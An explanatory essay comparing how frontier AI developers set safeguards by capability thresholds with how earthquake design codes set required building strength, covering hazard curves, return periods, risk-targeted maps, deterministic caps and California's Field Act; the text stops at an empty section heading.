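# Setting frontier AI safeguards by severity of harm when probabilities are unknown: a comparison with earthquake design codes

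## The problem: how much protection to require when the odds are unknown

Setting safeguards by severity means requiring protection based on the harm a failure could do, without waiting for an estimate of its likelihood. Earthquake engineers have used a version of this approach for decades. Companies developing the most capable AI models began using another around 2023, mostly without reference to the engineers' work.

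It is hard to decide how strong a hospital should be when nobody knows how often large earthquakes strike nearby. Dawson City, in Canada's Yukon territory, is an example. It has a small hospital with six in-patient rooms and an emergency room, according to the Government of Yukon's *New health facility opens to serve people of the Dawson City area* (2013). The town lies less than 20 kilometres from a section of the Tintina fault. Researchers warn in the Juneau Empire's *Tintina Fault in the Yukon prone to large quakes, study reveals* (2025) that a rupture there could damage the Klondike and Dempster highways and cut the town off. The injured might then have nowhere else to go. The large earthquakes known on this section are prehistoric. A team led from the University of Victoria found evidence of several and concluded that the fault could still produce one of up to magnitude 7.5. Theron Finley,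 who led the study, told the Whitehorse radio station CKRW that the team had estimated how fast the fault accumulates strain, but not how often large earthquakes release it. At the time, the team had taken sediment samples from a trench near the Dempster Highway, but laboratories had not yet dated them.

Anthropic, a US developer, faced a similar decision in 2025 about an AI model, Claude Opus 4. Its tests produced no definitive evidence that the model had reached the level of weapons-related ability that the company had named in advance as dangerous, but the company could not rule out that further testing would. Anthropic released the model with stronger protections than it had given any earlier one, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar precautions that year (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The worry was that a model might help a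 novice make a biological weapon. More recently, an international group of experts cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) warned, without giving a number, that frontier models are lowering the expertise such misuse requires.

### What a building code does, and what an AI safeguard does

A building code is a set of rules for the design, construction, alteration and maintenance of buildings. In the United States, states and local jurisdictions adopt and enforce these codes (MCD Magazine, *Building Seismic Safety Council Updates Earthquake Design Provisions for FEMA*, 2020). The earthquake chapters require a designer to show that a structure can withstand a stated amount of shaking, called the design level. Drafters of American codes start from recommendations known as the NEHRP Provisions. Lizundia's *2020 NEHRP Training Materials* (2021) lists their aims as avoiding deaths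 and serious injuries from collapse, falling components or released chemicals; keeping exits usable; avoiding loss of function in critical facilities; and reducing repair costs "where practicable". Because the aim on repair costs is qualified, an ordinary building that everyone leaves alive but that the owner then has to demolish may still have met most of these aims. A hospital in the same condition has not, because it is a critical facility and has lost its function.

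A current AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data instead of following hand-written instructions. A general-purpose model can write software, translate and answer questions about chemistry without being a specialist in any of them. Frontier models are the most capable of these. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Testers may compare its results on set tasks with those of experts, or they may run an uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with only the internet. In one evaluation that Bengio and colleagues describe, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent harm, such as a filter that blocks dangerous questions and answers, or security that makes the model hard to steal.

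An evaluation measures a model's ability. A score above 94% of virologists is relevant to the danger, but the score alone is not enough to calculate the chance that somebody will use the model to make a weapon. Finley's strain rate has the same limitation, since it is relevant to earthquake danger but does not measure how often earthquakes occur.

### Hazard, consequence, probability and risk

The United States Geological Survey defines a hazard as a dangerous process, substance, activity or condition that may cause harm. The fault is a hazard, and so is a model that can guide a would-be poisoner through a laboratory procedure. The consequence is the harm that follows, which can be counted in deaths, injuries or money. The unmitigated consequence is the harm that would follow if no protective measure worked.

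Probability measures how likely the harm is over a stated period, such as a year or the life of a building. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that it can come from historical data, a model or expert judgement. A judgement about something that has never happened has less standing than a count of past events, because there is no record to check it against.

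Risk combines probability with consequence. Koessler and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report* define it in almost the same words, and USGS adds that people sometimes express it as the product of the two. The meaning of "hazard" varies more. Seismologists use "seismic hazard" for the probability of shaking and other earthquake effects, as in IRIS's *Take 2*, a teaching animation on this confusion. Strong shaking is therefore comparatively likely in a place with high seismic hazard, whereas "hazard" in writing on AI usually implies nothing about likelihood.

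### Two rules for requiring protection

A probability-weighted rule sets protection according to expected harm, which is the estimated probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, using invented figures, that stronger construction costs 50,000 dollars a year and would prevent 100 million dollars of harm in an earthquake. If the earthquake has one chance in 1,000 of striking in a given year, the expected harm is 100,000 dollars a year and the work is worth its price. At one chance in 10,000, the expected harm is 10,000 dollars a year, which is less than the work costs. The break-even probability is one in 2,000. Someone who knows only that the true probability lies between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 therefore cannot decide using this rule alone.

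A consequence trigger is a rule that requires protection once the possible harm is severe enough, without using a numerical probability. Canadian code text reproduced by BILD Alberta (2024), a builders' association, classifies buildings this way, so a hospital can be classified without knowing anything about the nearest fault. Hospitals, power stations and public water treatment plants are post-disaster buildings, meaning they are essential after a disaster. Schools and community centres are in the high importance category, which ranks above the normal category.

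The equivalent in AI is the capability threshold, an ability that a developer says would require stronger safeguards if a model had it. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Forum reports that capability thresholds are the most common type of threshold in developers' safety frameworks, which set out how companies will manage severe risks.

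Other industries often set a risk threshold instead of such a trigger, which means they limit the probability of a given amount of harm. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and below one in a million it is broadly acceptable. Such a limit doesn't require multiplying harm by probability, but it depends on the probability estimate as much as a probability-weighted rule does. The Forum points out that aviation can rely on such estimates because it has empirical data and well-understood failure modes.

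There are good reasons to use probabilities when they exist. Koessler and colleagues argue that explicit limits on risk help a company spend its safety budget consistently, and make it harder for the company to choose a level of acceptable risk that justifies a release it already wants. They concede that such limits also create an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A consequence trigger, which depends only on severity, avoids that incentive because nobody has to estimate a probability. But it cannot distinguish a disaster with odds of one in a hundred from one with odds of one in a billion, and people can imagine an endless number of severe disasters.

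### Three kinds of ignorance

"The odds are unknown" can mean several things, and the remedy depends on which one applies. The Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons why AI risk thresholds are hard to set: there is no historical data, failures may take unprecedented forms, and interactions between technology and society are hard to model. These roughly correspond to three kinds of ignorance in earthquake engineering.

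**Dawson City has too few recorded events to estimate a rate.** If large earthquakes strike a fault at random, once every 1,000 years on average, the chance that 150 years of records contain none is 86%. If the average is once every 10,000 years, the chance is 98.5%. A record with no large earthquakes therefore fits both rates almost equally well, although expected harm is ten times higher at the first. Knowing the strain rate narrows the range of possible earthquake rates but still leaves more than one. For example, a fault that accumulates a millimetre of slip a year may release it in slips of one metre every 1,000 years or three metres every 3,000.

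Geologists can sometimes estimate how often large earthquakes occur on a fault even where none has been recorded. The Salt Lake City segment of the Wasatch fault in Utah last ruptured around 1,400 years ago. Geologists have nonetheless identified at least 22 earthquakes of about magnitude 7 on the fault's five central segments over roughly 6,000 years, and the Earthquake Engineering Research Institute (EERI, 2015) gives an average repeat time of 1,300 to 1,500 years for the Salt Lake City segment. *Earthquake forecast for the Wasatch Front region of the Intermountain West* (DuRoss, 2016) reports that a working group estimated a 43% probability of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.75 or greater in the wider region within 50 years. The trench near the Dempster Highway may eventually allow a similar estimate for Dawson City.

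Geologists can find and date traces of past earthquakes, but AI developers have no such record for the catastrophes at issue, and capable models have existed for only a few years. The nearest substitute is the uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task. Researchers often cannot test the dangerous task itself without risking a breach of national security law or the weapons conventions, so they test harmless procedures that resemble it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the limitations of these studies. Early ones found little or no effect, while a later one found substantial help on the substitute tasks. The early samples were also small, possibly unrepresentative and soon out of date.

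**Experts sometimes disagree on the model**, meaning the theory of how the harm comes about, and more data may not settle the matter. Researchers at the University of Kentucky hold that the standard probabilistic method of assessing seismic hazard has intrinsic drawbacks and may not be appropriate. Part of their objection is to how the method treats uncertainty, so they and its supporters could agree on every past earthquake and still want buildings designed differently. In AI, the dispute is about what stops people from making biological weapons now. Some experts think that expert guidance on demand already makes the task somewhat easier than the internet alone did. Others stress that a novice must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. Experts also disagree about whether AI mostly helps people who already have the skills or mostly brings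 in new people. The same test score implies a high probability of harm on some of these views and a low one on others, and it is hard to say what an average of those probabilities would measure.

**Outcomes nobody has listed** The effects of earthquakes are familiar: shaking, ground rupture, landslides, tsunamis and the liquefaction of wet soil. Surprises tend to come from faults that nobody had recognised as dangerous, or from weaknesses in buildings that nobody had noticed. For example, the Dawson City hospital opened more than eleven years before Finley's study appeared, so its designers did not have the study's evidence about the Tintina fault. With AI, the list of possible outcomes is itself uncertain, because models sometimes acquire abilities during training that their developers did not predict, and people then use them in settings too varied for anyone to test in advance.

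Scarce events are a serious problem for earthquake engineering in some regions, as are disputed models in a few, while unlisted outcomes are only a minor one. Frontier AI has all three problems. Unlisted outcomes deserve more attention than they usually get in arguments for consequence triggers, because a trigger does not solve that problem. A developer can set a threshold for help with pathogens without knowing the odds of an attack, but cannot set one for a harm no one has thought of.

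### Both systems are mixtures

Neither field applies either rule in a pure form. Seismic codes start from a calculation of how often each level of shaking is likely at a site, then set stricter requirements for buildings whose failure would do more harm. In *Summary of a code analysis of the National Building Code*, a review of the Canadian code, Calder, Girault and colleagues (2025) recommend that the code state more clearly how a building of each importance category should perform at each level of earthquake hazard. The probabilistic part also involves value judgements, because somebody has to choose which probability of shaking a map should show. USGS's *What is seismic hazard?* says a non-technical user's choice should reflect "how anxious one is to avoid earthquake shaking".

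Capability thresholds depend partly on a judgement about probability. The Frontier Model Forum defines them as abilities at which a model, without mitigation, may pose unacceptable levels of risk. Risk includes likelihood, so whoever sets the threshold has already judged, without giving a number, that a model with this ability would lead to harm often enough to matter. Koessler and colleagues would like companies to make that judgement explicit by defining risk thresholds and using them to help set the capability thresholds. Companies would then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for actual decisions, including releases, because those are easier to test.

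In practice, the two fields differ in emphasis. Engineers mostly start with probability and adjust for consequence, while AI developers start with consequence and leave probability largely unstated. This raises two questions. The first is when a rule triggered by consequence leads to better decisions than one weighted by probability. A badly wrong probability may be worse than none, but ignoring a good one is wasteful. The second is what warnings AI developers can take from the history of earthquake engineering, in which the ground has shaken harder than the design level and buildings have collapsed even though a requirement applied to them.

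## From earthquake rates to the shaking a building must withstand

An earthquake rate counts events per year, but an engineer sizing a column needs to know how hard the ground will shake. Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis converts earthquake rates into a hazard curve for each site, which shows how many times a year, on average, the shaking exceeds each level. The American engineer Allin Cornell published the method in *Engineering seismic risk analysis* (1968), and USGS uses it in the national hazard model behind American building codes. Code committees then decide which point on the curve a building must withstand.

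### Building a hazard curve

The analysis begins with a list of sources, the places where earthquakes can start. *The 2023 US 50-State National Seismic Hazard Model* (Petersen, Shumway and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with about 1,000 fault sections in the western United States. The model also has a grid of points six kilometres apart, to allow for earthquakes on unmapped faults.

Each source needs a recurrence rate. For a fault, geologists infer the rate from how fast the fault slips and from traces of past ruptures, as on the Wasatch. For the grid, USGS relies on a catalogue of 66,272 earthquakes in the contiguous states, the earliest from 1568. Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, and the Gutenberg–Richter relation describes the proportion:

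log₁₀ N = a − bm

N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or greater, a reflects how active the area is, and b sets how quickly the numbers fall as magnitude increases. In the western states, USGS uses b = 0.81, so earthquakes become about 6.5 times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude. Seismologists can use the relation to estimate the rate of magnitude 7 earthquakes from a record that contains only smaller ones. Where large earthquakes are rare, much of the estimate may depend on that extrapolation.

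The last input is a ground-motion model, which gives the range of shaking to expect from an earthquake of a given magnitude at a given distance. The range is wide. The Building Seismic Safety Council's *BSSC Project 17 Final Report* (2019) plots recordings from eight earthquakes of about magnitude 7, in which peak ground acceleration ten kilometres from the rupture ran from 0.15g to 1.0g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Differences in soil and fault type explain part of the scatter, but modern models that include them still leave a good deal unexplained.

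The hazard integral combines these inputs:

λ(x) = Σᵢ νᵢ ∫∫ P(X > x | m, r) fᵢ(m, r) dm dr

Here λ(x) is the yearly rate at which shaking at the site exceeds x, and νᵢ is the yearly rate of earthquakes on source i. The function fᵢ(m, r) describes how likely each combination of magnitude m and distance r is for that source. P(X > x | m, r), which comes from the ground-motion model, is the chance that an earthquake of magnitude m at distance r shakes the site harder than x. The calculation multiplies the rate of each possible earthquake by this chance and adds up the results.

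This example uses invented numbers for a site with only two sources of earthquakes. A fault ten kilometres away produces a magnitude 7 earthquake every 250 years on average, and smaller faults nearby together produce a magnitude 6 every 25 years. Suppose the larger earthquake has a 25% chance of exceeding 0.5g at the site and the smaller one a 1% chance. The yearly rate of exceeding 0.5g is then 0.004 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.01, which is 0.0014, or once in about 700 years. If the chances of exceeding 0.8g are 8% and 0.2%, the rate is 0.0004, or once in 2,500 years. These are two points on the site's hazard curve, and repeating the calculation for other levels of shaking gives the rest.

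### Return periods

The return period T is the inverse of the yearly rate. Codes more often state the probability P of at least one exceedance in t years, with t usually set at 50. If exceedances occur independently and at a constant average rate, then P = 1 − e^(−t/T), and rearranging gives

T = −t / ln(1 − P)

For a 10% chance of exceedance in 50 years, ln(0.9) is −0.1054, so the return period T is about 475 years. For a 2% chance in 50 years, ln(0.98) is −0.0202, so T is about 2,475 years. These are average intervals and do not indicate when an exceedance will occur. The chance that shaking exceeds the 475-year level at least once in any given 475 years is 63%.

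Nobody has 2,475 years of instrumental records, but the method does not always need them. In the example above, the 2,500-year shaking comes mainly from a fault that ruptures every 250 years, and only about one rupture in twelve shakes the site that hard. The long return period therefore depends as much on the scatter in the ground-motion model as on the fault's history. The history matters far more at a site where the large earthquake itself occurs once in 2,000 years.

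The assumption that earthquakes are independent is imperfect, since aftershocks cluster. Partly for that reason, Petersen and colleagues consider their estimates best defined for return periods between about 475 and 10,000 years. For longer return periods, the prehistoric evidence is too hard to interpret without detailed study of individual faults.

### Logic trees for rival models

Experts disagree about many of the inputs, and the standard way to handle this is a logic tree. Each fork in the tree is a disputed question, such as how fast a fault slips or which ground-motion model to use. Each branch is an answer with a weight, and the weights at a fork add up to one. A complete path through the tree gives one hazard curve, whose weight is the product of the weights along the path. For example, a path through two branches weighted 0.6 and 1/3 has a weight of 0.2. The mean hazard curve is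 the weighted average of all these curves.

Averaging earthquake rates favours the higher estimate. If estimates of one earthquake in 500 years and one in 5,000 years get equal weight, the mean rate is 0.0011 a year, or about one in 900 years, which is much nearer the first estimate than the second. Petersen and colleagues warn that outliers can shift the mean considerably, especially upwards.

The weights come from expert judgement, published selection criteria and how well each model fits the data. USGS generally gives models equal weight unless one has a clear advantage, in which case it may use a ratio such as one third to two thirds. More than 50 scientists and engineers reviewed the 2023 model, and where they disagreed USGS followed the consensus without requiring unanimity. Even with this careful procedure, a weight is still a statement of confidence, and no count of past earthquakes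 can show that a weight of one third should have been a quarter.

The spread between paths gives some idea of how much the disagreement matters. At the five sites that Petersen and colleagues analysed, the 5th and 95th percentiles for the 2%-in-50-years shaking differ by a factor of about two or three, and the true spread may be larger because the analysis left out some branches. In New York City, for example, the estimated short-period shaking rose by 77% between the 2018 and 2023 models, and the earlier mean lies close to the 5th percentile of the later range. In *Recommendations of Project ’17 Planning Committee for Next-Generation Ground Motion Maps*, Hamburger, Luco and colleagues (2017) complain that the design maps nonetheless give values to two or three digits. As a result, they say, small and statistically insignificant revisions move the requirements up and down, and engineers lose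 confidence in the maps.

### The 1997 change: rarer shaking, then two-thirds of it

Code writers must choose how rare shaking should be before a building may fail, because a hazard curve alone cannot determine this. American codes still follow a framework from the 1970s, drafted after the 1971 San Fernando earthquake damaged many modern buildings that had complied with the code. Its drafters chose shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years.

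That choice suited the West better than the East. Large earthquakes are frequent enough in California that 475-year shaking is already unusually strong for the faults concerned. In the central and eastern states, a 475-year level could almost entirely leave out the rare large earthquakes. Scientists in the 1990s thought that return periods of more than 2,000 years were needed to account for a repeat of the 1811–12 New Madrid earthquakes in the Mississippi valley. The committee also had in mind the magnitude 6.8 earthquake in Armenia in 1988. According to the Building Seismic Safety Council, it struck on a known active fault, brought down hundreds of buildings and killed an estimated 25,000 to 50,000 people.

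The 1997 NEHRP Provisions therefore moved to the level of shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, and called it the maximum considered earthquake. The name is misleading, because it refers to shaking at a site rather than to an earthquake, and stronger shaking is possible. The required performance also dropped from protecting occupants' lives to avoiding collapse.

Engineers believed that a building designed to the existing code could take about 1.5 times its design shaking with little risk of collapse. A building that had to survive the mapped shaking could therefore be designed, using the familiar methods, for two-thirds of it (1 divided by 1.5), which is the origin of the two-thirds factor. The factor also kept requirements in coastal California close to their previous levels, which the Building Seismic Safety Council lists among the reasons for adopting it.

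### Aiming at a chance of collapse

Some cities in the Southeast refused to adopt the new maps. They objected mainly that the maps showed shaking comparable to California's, although damaging earthquakes were much more common in California. They did not think an equal chance of strong shaking meant equal risk.

Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007), in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*, worked out why. If every building fell at exactly the mapped shaking and never below it, a uniform 2% chance of exceedance would mean a uniform 2% chance of collapse. Real buildings vary in workmanship and materials, and two earthquakes with the same peak force can do different damage. The shaking that brings a building down is therefore uncertain. The collapse integral combines that uncertainty with the hazard curve:

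P(collapse in a year) = ∫ P(S > c) f(c) dc

Here c is the building's capacity, meaning the shaking it can resist without collapsing, and f(c) is the probability density of that capacity. P(S > c) is the yearly chance of shaking stronger than c, taken from the hazard curve. The integral sums these chances over all possible capacities, weighting each chance by how likely that capacity is.

For f(c), Luco and colleagues used a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.8. They set its position by assuming a 10% chance of collapse at the mapped shaking, based partly on computer simulations of code-compliant buildings. With these values, the median building would survive shaking up to about 2.8 times the mapped value (e^(1.28 × 0.8)).

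The chance of collapse in 50 years is close to 1%. Multiplying the 2% chance of exceedance by the 10% chance of collapse gives only 0.2%, which is too low because shaking that exceeds the mapped level may exceed it by a lot, and the chance of collapse is then well above 10%. The multiplication also leaves out weaker shaking, which is more frequent and can still bring down an unusually weak building.

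Two sites with similar mapped shaking can have different collapse risks because their hazard curves differ in shape. The mapped shaking was 1.38g at a site in the San Francisco Bay Area and 1.29g at one near Memphis. Both figures are spectral accelerations, which measure the peak response of a simple structure that sways with a period of 0.2 seconds. A building designed for the mapped shaking had a 1.1% chance of collapse in 50 years at the Bay Area site and 0.7% near Memphis. Shaking somewhat below the mapped level is more frequent at the Bay Area site, so a weak building there is more often shaken hard enough to collapse. To bring both sites to 1%, Luco and colleagues raised the first value to 1.44g and cut the second to 1.04g. Elsewhere near New Madrid, around Charleston and on the Oregon coast, reductions reached about 30%.

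The 2009 NEHRP Provisions adopted this approach, with a target of a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years for ordinary buildings. Buildings whose failure would do more harm must meet further requirements. The target was a round number close to the average that Luco and colleagues had calculated for the western states under the existing maps, and was not derived by weighing lives against construction costs. It therefore made existing western practice the standard for the rest of the country.

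The 1% is also theoretical. Hamburger and colleagues report that knowledgeable engineers generally think the underlying procedure significantly overestimates the collapse risk of most real buildings. *Modifications to risk-targeted seismic design maps for subduction and near-fault hazards* (Liel, Luco and colleagues, 2015) found that the generic collapse curve may underestimate the risk where the local type of earthquake differs from those used to derive the curve. The target is more useful for comparing sites than for predicting how many buildings will collapse.

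### The scenario-earthquake cap

Near the most active faults, American codes depart from the target. The drafters of the 1997 Provisions found that 2,475-year shaking close to faults such as the San Andreas was far stronger than anything they had designed for. An approximate formula from the Building Seismic Safety Council explains why:

percentile of the shaking = 1 − (return period of the earthquake / return period of the shaking)

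If a fault ruptures every 250 years and the code requires designing for 2,500-year shaking, a building must withstand the 90th percentile of the shaking that earthquake might produce. The committee thought this was unreasonable. Its members also suspected that much of the scatter in the ground-motion models of the day came from the crudeness of the models, and that such extreme shaking was not a real possibility.

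They therefore introduced a cap based on a scenario earthquake. The engineer assumes that a large earthquake occurs on the nearby fault, calculates the shaking, and takes the 84th percentile, one standard deviation above the median. How often the earthquake occurs does not enter into that calculation. The current rule, as given in USGS's *Gridded risk-targeted spectral response acceleration data*, is

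mapped shaking = min[risk-targeted value, max(84th-percentile value, lower limit)]

The lower limit prevents the cap from reducing requirements at sites with moderate hazard. For short, stiff buildings on rock, this limit has been 1.5g. If the risk-targeted value is 2.6g and the scenario gives 1.9g, the map shows 1.9g. If the scenario gives 1.2g instead, the map shows 1.5g.

The cap can only lower the requirement, and it greatly increases the risk of collapse. Luco, Liu and Rukstales (2017), in *A Risk-Targeted Alternative to Deterministic Capping of Maximum Considered Earthquake Ground Motion*, calculated this risk for the 2015 Provisions. In the capped areas, where 11 to 12 million people live, the chance of collapse in 50 years is typically 2–3% and reaches 9.5%. Along parts of the San Andreas fault, the return period of the mapped shaking falls to 181 years. The increase in risk is also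 uneven, with the risk ranging from 1% to 7% among sites where the 2,475-year shaking is about twice the lower limit.

Cook, Liel and colleagues (2019) examined economic losses instead of collapse in *Implications of seismic design values for economic losses*. At the capped sites they studied, design values were up to 30% below the risk-targeted ones, and expected earthquake losses were up to 40% higher.

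The cap has a reasonable defence. When the scenario earthquake occurs, a Californian building designed to the capped value has only a 16% chance of experiencing stronger shaking. At Memphis, the Building Seismic Safety Council puts the chance that a repeat of the New Madrid earthquakes would exceed the 2,475-year level at about 30%. The Californian building is therefore better protected when its earthquake strikes, but it may be much more likely to collapse over 50 years because that earthquake happens more often. Both comparisons are valid, but a resident who expects to live near the fault for decades has more reason to care about the 50-year risk.

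### Proposals to end the cap

*Risk-targeted alternatives to deterministic ground motion caps in U.S. seismic provisions* (Stewart, Luco and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways to phase out the deterministic cap. One would accept slightly more risk everywhere. Preliminary work for the Building Seismic Safety Council suggested that a return period of about 1,250 years would give a roughly uniform 1.5% chance of collapse in 50 years, with no need for a cap. By then, scientists had concluded that large New Madrid earthquakes were more frequent than they had thought in the 1990s, so the 2,475-year return period seemed less necessary. Hamburger and colleagues note that if the 1997 committee had chosen shaking with a 5% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, a return period of about 975 years, it might never have needed the cap.

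The shorter return period was a problem for a handful of eastern cities. Under it, the main earthquake threatening Charleston or New York would have about a 50% chance of producing stronger short-period shaking than the map showed. The committee judged the added risk unacceptable.

The other proposal would keep 1% for most of the country and openly allow a higher figure near active faults. Luco and colleagues (2017) explore a version in which the target rises in proportion to the hazard, reaching 2% where the 2,475-year shaking is twice the lower limit and about 3% at most. The mapped shaking would change by no more than 20% for over 90% of people in capped areas. San Jose's short-period value would rise from 1.5g to 1.9g, while Los Angeles's would fall from 2.0g to 1.7g. Along parts of the San Andreas fault, the mapped shaking would increase by up to 70%.

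At a 2017 workshop, 32 of 62 participants voted to eliminate the caps, some with reservations, and 14 voted to keep them. The committee kept them. It was unwilling to specify a higher risk target near faults and preferred that the risk there remain "an essentially uncontrolled outcome of a magnitude selection process". This is hard to defend on safety grounds, because the proposal would have limited collapse risk to about 3%, while the rule the committee retained had allowed 9.5%. The committee apparently retained it because the code does not have to state the 9.5% figure.

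### The rules now in force

The current American standard for loads on structures, ASCE 7-22, takes its maps from the 2020 NEHRP Provisions. *Use of the 2018 USGS National Seismic Hazard Model* (Luco and Rezaeian, 2021) explains that these provisions keep both the 1% target and the cap. How the scenario is chosen has changed. Earlier editions used a "characteristic" earthquake, a single best-estimate magnitude for each fault. California's newer earthquake model does not define such earthquakes, because it allows ruptures to jump between faults and produce a wide range of magnitudes. The committee now takes its scenarios from a breakdown of the hazard calculation that shows which faults contribute to the risk-targeted shaking, and uses the mean magnitude on each. In trials at several locations, the new caps were mostly similar to the old ones.

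Those maps use the 2018 hazard model. USGS has since produced the 2023 model, and *Mean Seismic Hazard Curves and Uniform-Hazard Ground Motion Values* (Altekruse, Powers and Milner, 2026) provides corrected results, released in August 2026, with separate datasets for different code applications. *Evaluating the U.S. Geological Survey's earthquake shaking hazard forecasts* (Jaiswal, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people living in areas with at least a 2% chance of very strong shaking in 50 years rises from 111.8 million under the 2018 model to 159.2 million under the 2023 model.

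The Council scheduled the next edition of the NEHRP Provisions, the eleventh, for 2026. The American Wood Council, a trade body, reports in *Shaping Seismic and Wind Design Criteria* that many proposed changes to ASCE 7 are based on the Provisions. Carter and Yuan listed design in regions of very high seismicity among the topics for the eleventh edition in *Mitigate seismic risk through earthquake resistant buildings*.

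### How far a wrong rate moves the design level

Suppose all this machinery works as intended but the earthquake rate is wrong. Over a limited range, a hazard curve often comes close to a power law:

λ(x) = Cx^(−k)

Under a power law, shaking exceeds a level a at a rate of C·a^(−k), where C is proportional to the earthquake rate and k measures how steep the curve is. Doubling the level makes exceeding it eight times rarer if k = 3, but only twice as rare if k = 1. If the code fixes a target rate λ₀, the design level is (C/λ₀)^(1/k). If the earthquake rate is too low by a factor f, so is C, and the correct design level is f^(1/k) times the one in use. The same result holds for risk-targeted shaking, because the collapse rate under a power law is also proportional to the mapped shaking raised to the power −k.

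| Rate too low by a factor of | Correct design level, k = 3 | k = 2 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 times higher | 1.4 times higher | 2 times higher |
| 4 | 1.6 times higher | 2 times higher | 4 times higher |
| 10 | 2.2 times higher | 3.2 times higher | 10 times higher |

If the earthquake rate is underestimated fourfold, a building at a site with a steep hazard curve has about 63% of the strength it should have. It falls short by a factor of about 1.6, slightly more than the margin of about 1.5 that engineers have traditionally counted on. At a site with a flat curve, the building has a quarter of the required strength. At both sites, shaking that the designer took for a 2,475-year event has a return period of about 620 years, and the chance that it will be exceeded in 50 years is nearly 8% instead of 2%.

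Flat curves are typical of regions where large earthquakes are rare. The 475-year shaking there comes mostly from modest earthquakes and the 2,475-year shaking from large ones, so the level climbs quickly as the rate falls. This also helps explain the uneven effect of the 1997 change, which made the mapped shaking 5.2 times rarer. With k = 3, the mapped value rises by a factor of 1.7, and the design level, set at two-thirds of that value, is only about 16% higher than before. With k = 1, the design level is 3.5 times what it was.

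The table gives only rough estimates, because real hazard curves bend and an error on one fault matters less if other sources contribute much of the hazard. The pattern is still a problem for a method that depends on rates. Rare large earthquakes leave a short record, which makes their rate uncertain, and they produce the flat curve that magnifies the effect of any error in that rate.

A scenario earthquake avoids the problem because the 84th-percentile shaking from a magnitude 7.5 earthquake is the same whether the fault ruptures every 200 years or every 2,000. But American codes use scenarios mainly along the San Andreas system, where earthquakes are frequent and their rates are comparatively well known. In Memphis and Charleston, the mapped shaking still depends on the estimated rate, even though an error in that rate would affect the design more there.

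## How codes demand more where failure would do more harm

Decades before engineers had hazard curves, California began ranking buildings by the harm their failure would do. On 10 March 1933 an earthquake at Long Beach destroyed 70 schools and seriously damaged another 120, according to the California Seismic Safety Commission's *The Field Act and its Relative Effectiveness in Reducing Earthquake Damage* (2009). It struck at 5:54 in the evening, when the classrooms were empty. Experts concluded that casualties would have been in the thousands during school hours, according to the California Department of Conservation's *The 1933 Long Beach Earthquake*. A month later the governor signed the Field Act, which moved the regulation of public school construction from local governments to a state agency.

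Whether the Act applies depends almost entirely on the consequences of a building's failure. It covers any new public school in California, whether or not there is an active fault nearby. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 21 § 1*, schools must withstand, without catastrophic collapse, earthquakes as severe as the strongest experienced in the state, although some repairable damage is acceptable. The regulation does not specify how often such earthquakes recur.

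### Why schools, and what the Act changed

Don Field, the assemblyman behind the Act, had wanted a code for all buildings. Olson tells the story in *Legislative Politics and Seismic Safety*, drawing on a 1957 interview with D. C. Willett, chief assistant to the state architect in 1933. Willett told Field that the state could not enforce a general code. A colleague suggested schools, and Willett adapted the dam safety law that California had passed in 1929 after the St. Francis Dam collapsed. He expected the public to accept strict rules for schools because schools held children and were publicly funded. Severity was therefore only part of the reason for singling out schools, since the Act did not cover crowded theatres, where a collapse might have killed as many people.

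About six weeks later, a second law, the Riley Act, covered most other buildings. Its main requirement, according to Turner's *Seventy Years of the Riley Act* (2004), was that a building resist a horizontal force of at least 2% of its design load, or a specified wind pressure if that stressed the building more. Cities and counties enforced the Riley Act, and breaking it was a misdemeanour, whereas breaking the Field Act was a felony.

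Schools have always differed from other buildings mainly in how they are checked. State engineers review a school's plans before construction, and an approved inspector watches the work continuously, whereas an ordinary building is inspected at certain milestones. Independent laboratories test the materials. The architects, engineers, inspectors and contractors must report, under penalty of perjury, that the building matches the plans. The design forces have mostly been similar. One exception is that the 1995 state code set forces on ceilings, cabinets and other nonstructural parts 15% higher for schools (California Seismic Safety Commission 2009, appendix).

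The Commission found no collapse of any Field Act building in the 15 damaging earthquakes it studied. Some of its comparisons are less informative than they look. In Kern County in 1952, Field Act schools lost less than 1% of their value and older schools lost 50%, but most of the older schools had no earthquake design at all. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, inspectors declared 1.4% of public school buildings near the epicentre unsafe, against 6% of similar commercial buildings. The 1.4% is a share of all buildings on the surveyed campuses, but the 6% is a share of only the commercial buildings that were inspected, which were probably more damaged than the rest.

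A juvenile detention facility at Sylmar, built in 1965, provides a better test. The same architects, engineers and contractors worked on its school buildings, which came under the Act, and its other buildings, which did not. In the 1971 San Fernando earthquake, the school buildings survived well and the others suffered major damage. This is only one site, but the result suggests that stricter checking can matter a great deal even when the designers are the same.

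The California Seismic Safety Commission (2020) estimates that the Act adds 1.5 to 4% to construction costs. Its 2009 study did not compare costs and benefits, so whether the extra cost is worthwhile remains a matter of judgement. The Act did not apply to existing buildings, and it gave the state no power to close a dangerous school. Children kept using older buildings until later laws set a deadline, eventually 1977, for districts to replace or strengthen them.

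### Risk categories and importance factors

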